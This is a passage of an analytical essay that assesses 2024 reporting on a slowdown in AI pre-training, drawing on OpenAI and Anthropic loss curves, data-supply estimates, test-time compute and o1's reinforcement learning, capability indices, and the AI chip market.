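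The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the chart. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict because each contains more text. If one tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and another into 285, a loss of 0.91 per token gives a total loss of 273 with the first and about 259 with the second. The model using the second would be 5% better at predicting the same text, but the chart would show no difference. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and the models that followed, but it could not have caused a bend in 2026, two years later.

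OpenAI also acknowledged that the test set was small, which makes individual points less reliable. But all the models were tested on the same text, and chance alone is unlikely to push a whole series of new models in the same direction. Mowshowitz doubted that the overall shape was an artefact.

A better reason for caution is that, as Techkoll reported, METR found no matching bend in two broad indices of AI capability, Epoch AI's and its own. But those indices measure finished models, so they also reflect post-training and test-time compute and may not closely follow a base model's loss.

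### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, published the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also discusses how far loss could help labs control the pace of development. Both companies' curves show loss falling over time.

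Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's article. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test texts, so nobody can compare their loss levels or tell from these charts which company had the better base model at a given time. Comparing each company with its own past is safer. If pre-training had stopped yielding improvements for everyone around 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too.

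The most likely explanation for OpenAI's flat years is therefore a problem specific to OpenAI. The case would be stronger with figures from Google, whose Gemini model had also reportedly fallen short in 2024, and with the amount of computation used for each point on both curves.

### The shortage of data

Hu and Tong also wrote that AI models had used up the easily accessible data. Under the scaling law, this would be a serious obstacle even for a lab with unlimited chips. If Chinchilla's developers had kept to 1.4 trillion tokens, no increase in the model's size could have brought the loss below about 1.85, because the penalty for limited data would have stayed at 0.163. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold would have brought the loss to 1.81.

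The claim was premature for text in general. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. They expected developers to be training on datasets of that size between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Meta's dataset for Llama 3 was about a twentieth of that size. With the 2022 constants, going from Meta's dataset to the full 300 trillion tokens would reduce the data penalty from 0.083 to 0.036, so there was still something to gain. But much of the remaining text was presumably harder to obtain or of lower quality, and the phrase "easily accessible" may have been meant to exclude it.

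Labs can also get more out of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever in 2025, and Jerry Han tried to measure how much this had helped. They took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were drawing on the whole web and training separate programs to pick out the most useful pages. Because the models had learned from different kinds of text, Patel and Han could not fairly compare their losses, and instead compared their scores on ten relatively easy tests.

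Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they amount to a factor of about 44. A lab could therefore have made a good deal of progress without more chips, mostly by choosing text well.

It is doubtful how far this applies to the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and Meta used almost four million times as many for Llama 3. They pointed out that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from the good parts of huge amounts of mediocre text. Strict selection may even do harm at that scale, because it leaves so little text that the lab has to repeat it many times. They also warned against undervaluing the work on models, because much of it went into keeping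 very large training runs stable and affordable, which does not show up as an efficiency gain in a small experiment.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is text written by other models. They argued that if it turns out to be a poor substitute for human writing, progress in pre-training will stall, because selecting from a fixed collection of text can improve it only so much. They had no particular reason to expect this. Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic were still falling in late 2026, two years after Reuters reported that the easy data was gone, so a shortage of text had not stopped progress in pre-training by then. Neither company's loss curve shows how much of the improvement came from new human writing and how much from synthetic text.

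## Test-time compute, the new path the report described

Between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly got better at predicting text, yet the products OpenAI built on them improved a great deal. The main reason was test-time compute, which Hu and Tong presented as the labs' new path. They described it as a way to improve a model already in use by having it "generate and evaluate multiple possibilities" and choose the best, instead of settling on one answer immediately. Labs do use that technique, but o1 mainly works in a different way.

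### Many attempts and one choice

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. But a program that picks one of the 20 answers at random is still right only 10% of the time. To get the full gain, developers need a reliable way to recognise the right answer. The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't, because a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again.

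For some problems, a correct answer is easy to recognize even when it is hard to find. The example in Sonya Huang's Sequoia Capital interview with Noam Brown and two other o1 researchers was a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but little time to check. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. Brown gave another example in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. A program that wrote sorting procedures almost at random would rarely produce a better one, but if it did, anybody could time the new procedure and see that it was faster. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a novel that way.

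When answers can't be checked, a program can sample several and return the most common one. This works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, 20 attempts will produce the right answer about twice and the wrong one about six times, so the program will usually return the wrong one.

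*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing o1, reports how much good selection helped at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 with extra programming training wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the rules allowed it to submit 50. Choosing them with test cases and a learned scoring function gave 213 points, while a random choice would have averaged 156. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection method, because the contest's judging identified the right programs. The model could evidently write much better solutions than its selection method could find.

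### How o1 learned to reason

The central change in o1 was that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a base model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI did not publish the exact method, but in the usual procedure, the model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program rewards those that reach that answer, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make similar solutions more likely. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

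A long chain of thought helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing more tokens lets it do more computation on a problem and build on its intermediate results. A reasoning model therefore uses test-time compute even when it makes one attempt.

Hu and Tong did mention this training. They wrote that the secret sauce of o1, which OpenAI had earlier called Q* and Strawberry, was "another set of training" on top of base models. But they had just explained test-time compute as choosing among several answers, so a reader could easily have thought o1 was GPT-4 with more attempts.

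OpenAI's results on the AIME mathematics contest show how much the training mattered. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o solved 12% on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem. A vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o was therefore present with a single attempt. Voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to a table in OpenAI's post (the 12% figure comes from the post's main text).

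The gains were uneven. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest built on abstract visual puzzles, found that o1 scored only modestly on its test.

Reasoning models have since done much harder work than school contests. Parekh wrote in *AI* (2026), a newsletter comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, that models now help prove mathematical theorems and find software flaws faster than people can. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. This was near the top of what METR's tests could measure. Better base models also contributed to these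 gains.

### Brown's poker comparison

The Reuters article cited Brown, who said that 20 seconds of thinking had helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and giving it 100,000 times as much training. Hu and Tong did not name the program, but it was almost certainly Libratus. Brown built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, and it beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017.

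Brown and Sandholm describe the method in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Before play, Libratus solved a simplified version of the game to produce a "blueprint", a strategy that was detailed for the early betting rounds but only approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached a later round, Libratus built a more detailed model of that situation and solved it during play, while making sure the new solution fitted the overall blueprint. This second calculation is the "thinking" in Brown's comparison.

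In the quotation, Brown also doesn't say what he measured. Researchers in this field usually measure exploitability, the amount a strategy would lose on average to an opponent who knew it and played the best possible reply. If that was his measure, he was comparing how much calculation during play reduced exploitability with how much a larger blueprint would have reduced it. The comparison must also be an extrapolation, because nobody could have trained a model 100,000 times larger for 100,000 times longer, which would take about ten billion times the computation.

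A huge multiple like this can also come from a modest improvement if scaling up brings slow returns. Suppose each doubling of a blueprint's size cut its errors by 4%. Halving the errors would take 17 doublings, which would make the blueprint about 130,000 times larger. A calculation during play that halved the errors would then match a 130,000-fold increase in scale.

There is little reason to expect the same multiple for language models. Poker has fixed rules and exact payoffs, so a program can calculate how good each move is. A language model that runs for longer only produces more text, and it often has no comparable way to check whether the text is right. In February 2023, when Brown worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, he told the research company Imbue (2023) in a podcast interview that how to use extra computation at inference was an open question. He said the methods for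 poker and Go were "relatively domain specific", but a truly general one could "unlock a lot of potential".

Chains of reasoning turned out to be a much more general method, so he was right about the direction. But neither his poker result nor OpenAI's AIME scores show how much more pre-training it would have taken to match o1.

### Better models with the same loss

Kaplan's December 2026 article gives the best evidence that the new path worked without better pre-training. It compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number. Loss measures the base model before reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but very different scores, most of the difference must come from something that came after the base model. The table gives the figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*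 (2026), an account of the article on a Chinese technology site, alongside the scores Epoch AI published on its own index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

OpenAI's o1 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but still scored below o1. Similarly, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates the least a model can do but not the most.

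Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to base safety limits on loss, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. Anthropic's index also relies mostly on internal tests, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. But for these four models, Epoch AI's scores are within two points of Anthropic's, and the order is the same.

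On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and o1 scored about 14 more than GPT-4o. By this measure, reasoning gave OpenAI a gain about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Bloomberg's sources had said that Orion did not bring a gain of that size. The comparison is rough, because equal differences on the index need not mean equal gains in ability. When the Reuters article appeared, customers had only o1-preview, which scored 136, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 137. OpenAI released the full o1 that December.

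These figures do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers. The two effects are hard to separate because the training teaches a model to make good use of a longer answer.

### The speed-up in 2024

Overall progress sped up, whereas it would have continued at its old pace if the new path had only made up for a slowdown in pre-training. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also grew 40% faster from October 2024. Reasoning models cannot have caused a change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, but that date is imprecise because it was estimated from a limited number of models.

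Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly. Its researchers fitted several kinds of curve to the early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three measures: the capabilities index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. Two separate straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

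The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI pointed out that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, though, because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

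In a later update, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The best models without reasoning were therefore still improving, though more slowly than before, when the series ended with GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

### Costs and limits

The computation needed to raise accuracy at test time grows quickly. OpenAI's 64-attempt vote on AIME used roughly 64 times as much computation as a single attempt and added 9 percentage points. Going from 64 attempts to 1,000 multiplied the computation by about 16 and added another 10 points, partly because of a better selection method. OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy show computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further step to the right multiplies the computation used.

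Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pre-training. In pre-training, that trend means each equal gain takes many times more computation than the last. On Anthropic's index, the step from o1 to o3 was 6.5 points, less than half the step from GPT-4o to o1. Some decline is natural, since the earlier step included the one-time gain from learning to reason.

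*AI in 2025*, a review of that year's developments, predicted that further scaling of reinforcement learning would help less than it had in 2025 because the method was so inefficient. It also inferred that labs could not afford to scale up pre-training at the same time. By mid-2026 the slowdown had not happened. Epoch AI's best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. But Cotra and Denain showed that base models had begun to improve quickly again by then, at least at OpenAI, so reinforcement learning may not have kept up that pace alone.

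Test-time compute also depends on pre-training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the successes a model produces. A base model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will usually succeed at least once in 20 tries, but one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 0.2% chance of doing so, which leaves the training almost nothing to reward. *LIMO* (2025), a paper on teaching models to reason from a small number of examples, similarly proposes that a task's difficulty matters less than how complete the model's pre-trained knowledge is and how well the examples show the model how to use it.

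Brown agrees that pre-training matters. In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he said that from about 2017 to 2021, researchers tried to train systems by reinforcement learning with no human data. This worked in Go but did poorly in the video game StarCraft. Pre-training on internet text proved so effective that he does not expect labs to abandon it soon. Hu and Tong likewise reported in 2024 that OpenAI planned to apply o1's training to "more and bigger base models".

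### Inference clouds and Nvidia's chips

Hu and Tong also reported that Sonya Huang expected computing to move from training clusters to inference clouds, which run finished models on servers spread over many sites. They added that Nvidia, which dominated the market for training chips, could face more competition in inference.

The first forecast is only partly right. Single training runs became less important, at least at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Even 10²⁶ operations is less than three times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. But Kaplan still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and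 reinforcement learning.

The line between training and inference has also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which is the same work it does for customers, so a chip can be running inference as part of a training run. In November 2026, Parekh put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. These totals do not separate training from serving customers, but they do show that the shift did not reduce demand for large computing facilities.

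Nvidia faced stronger competition, mainly from Google's own chips, called TPUs. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argued that TPUs gave Google and Anthropic an advantage in running very large models for many users. Nesov expected OpenAI, which had no access to TPUs on that scale, to wait for a future Nvidia system that would not be widely installed until 2029. This is one observer's forecast, but it is consistent with Hu and Tong's expectation that Nvidia would face competition in inference.

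Nvidia's quarterly revenue still more than tripled, from $35.08 billion in November 2024 to $115.8 billion two years later, according to the news agency Xinhua, with about 93% of it from data centres. Nvidia could have lost market share over that period if the market grew faster than its sales. The investors whom Hu and Tong described as weighing the effect on their "expensive bets" had also done well on paper. Parekh valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.
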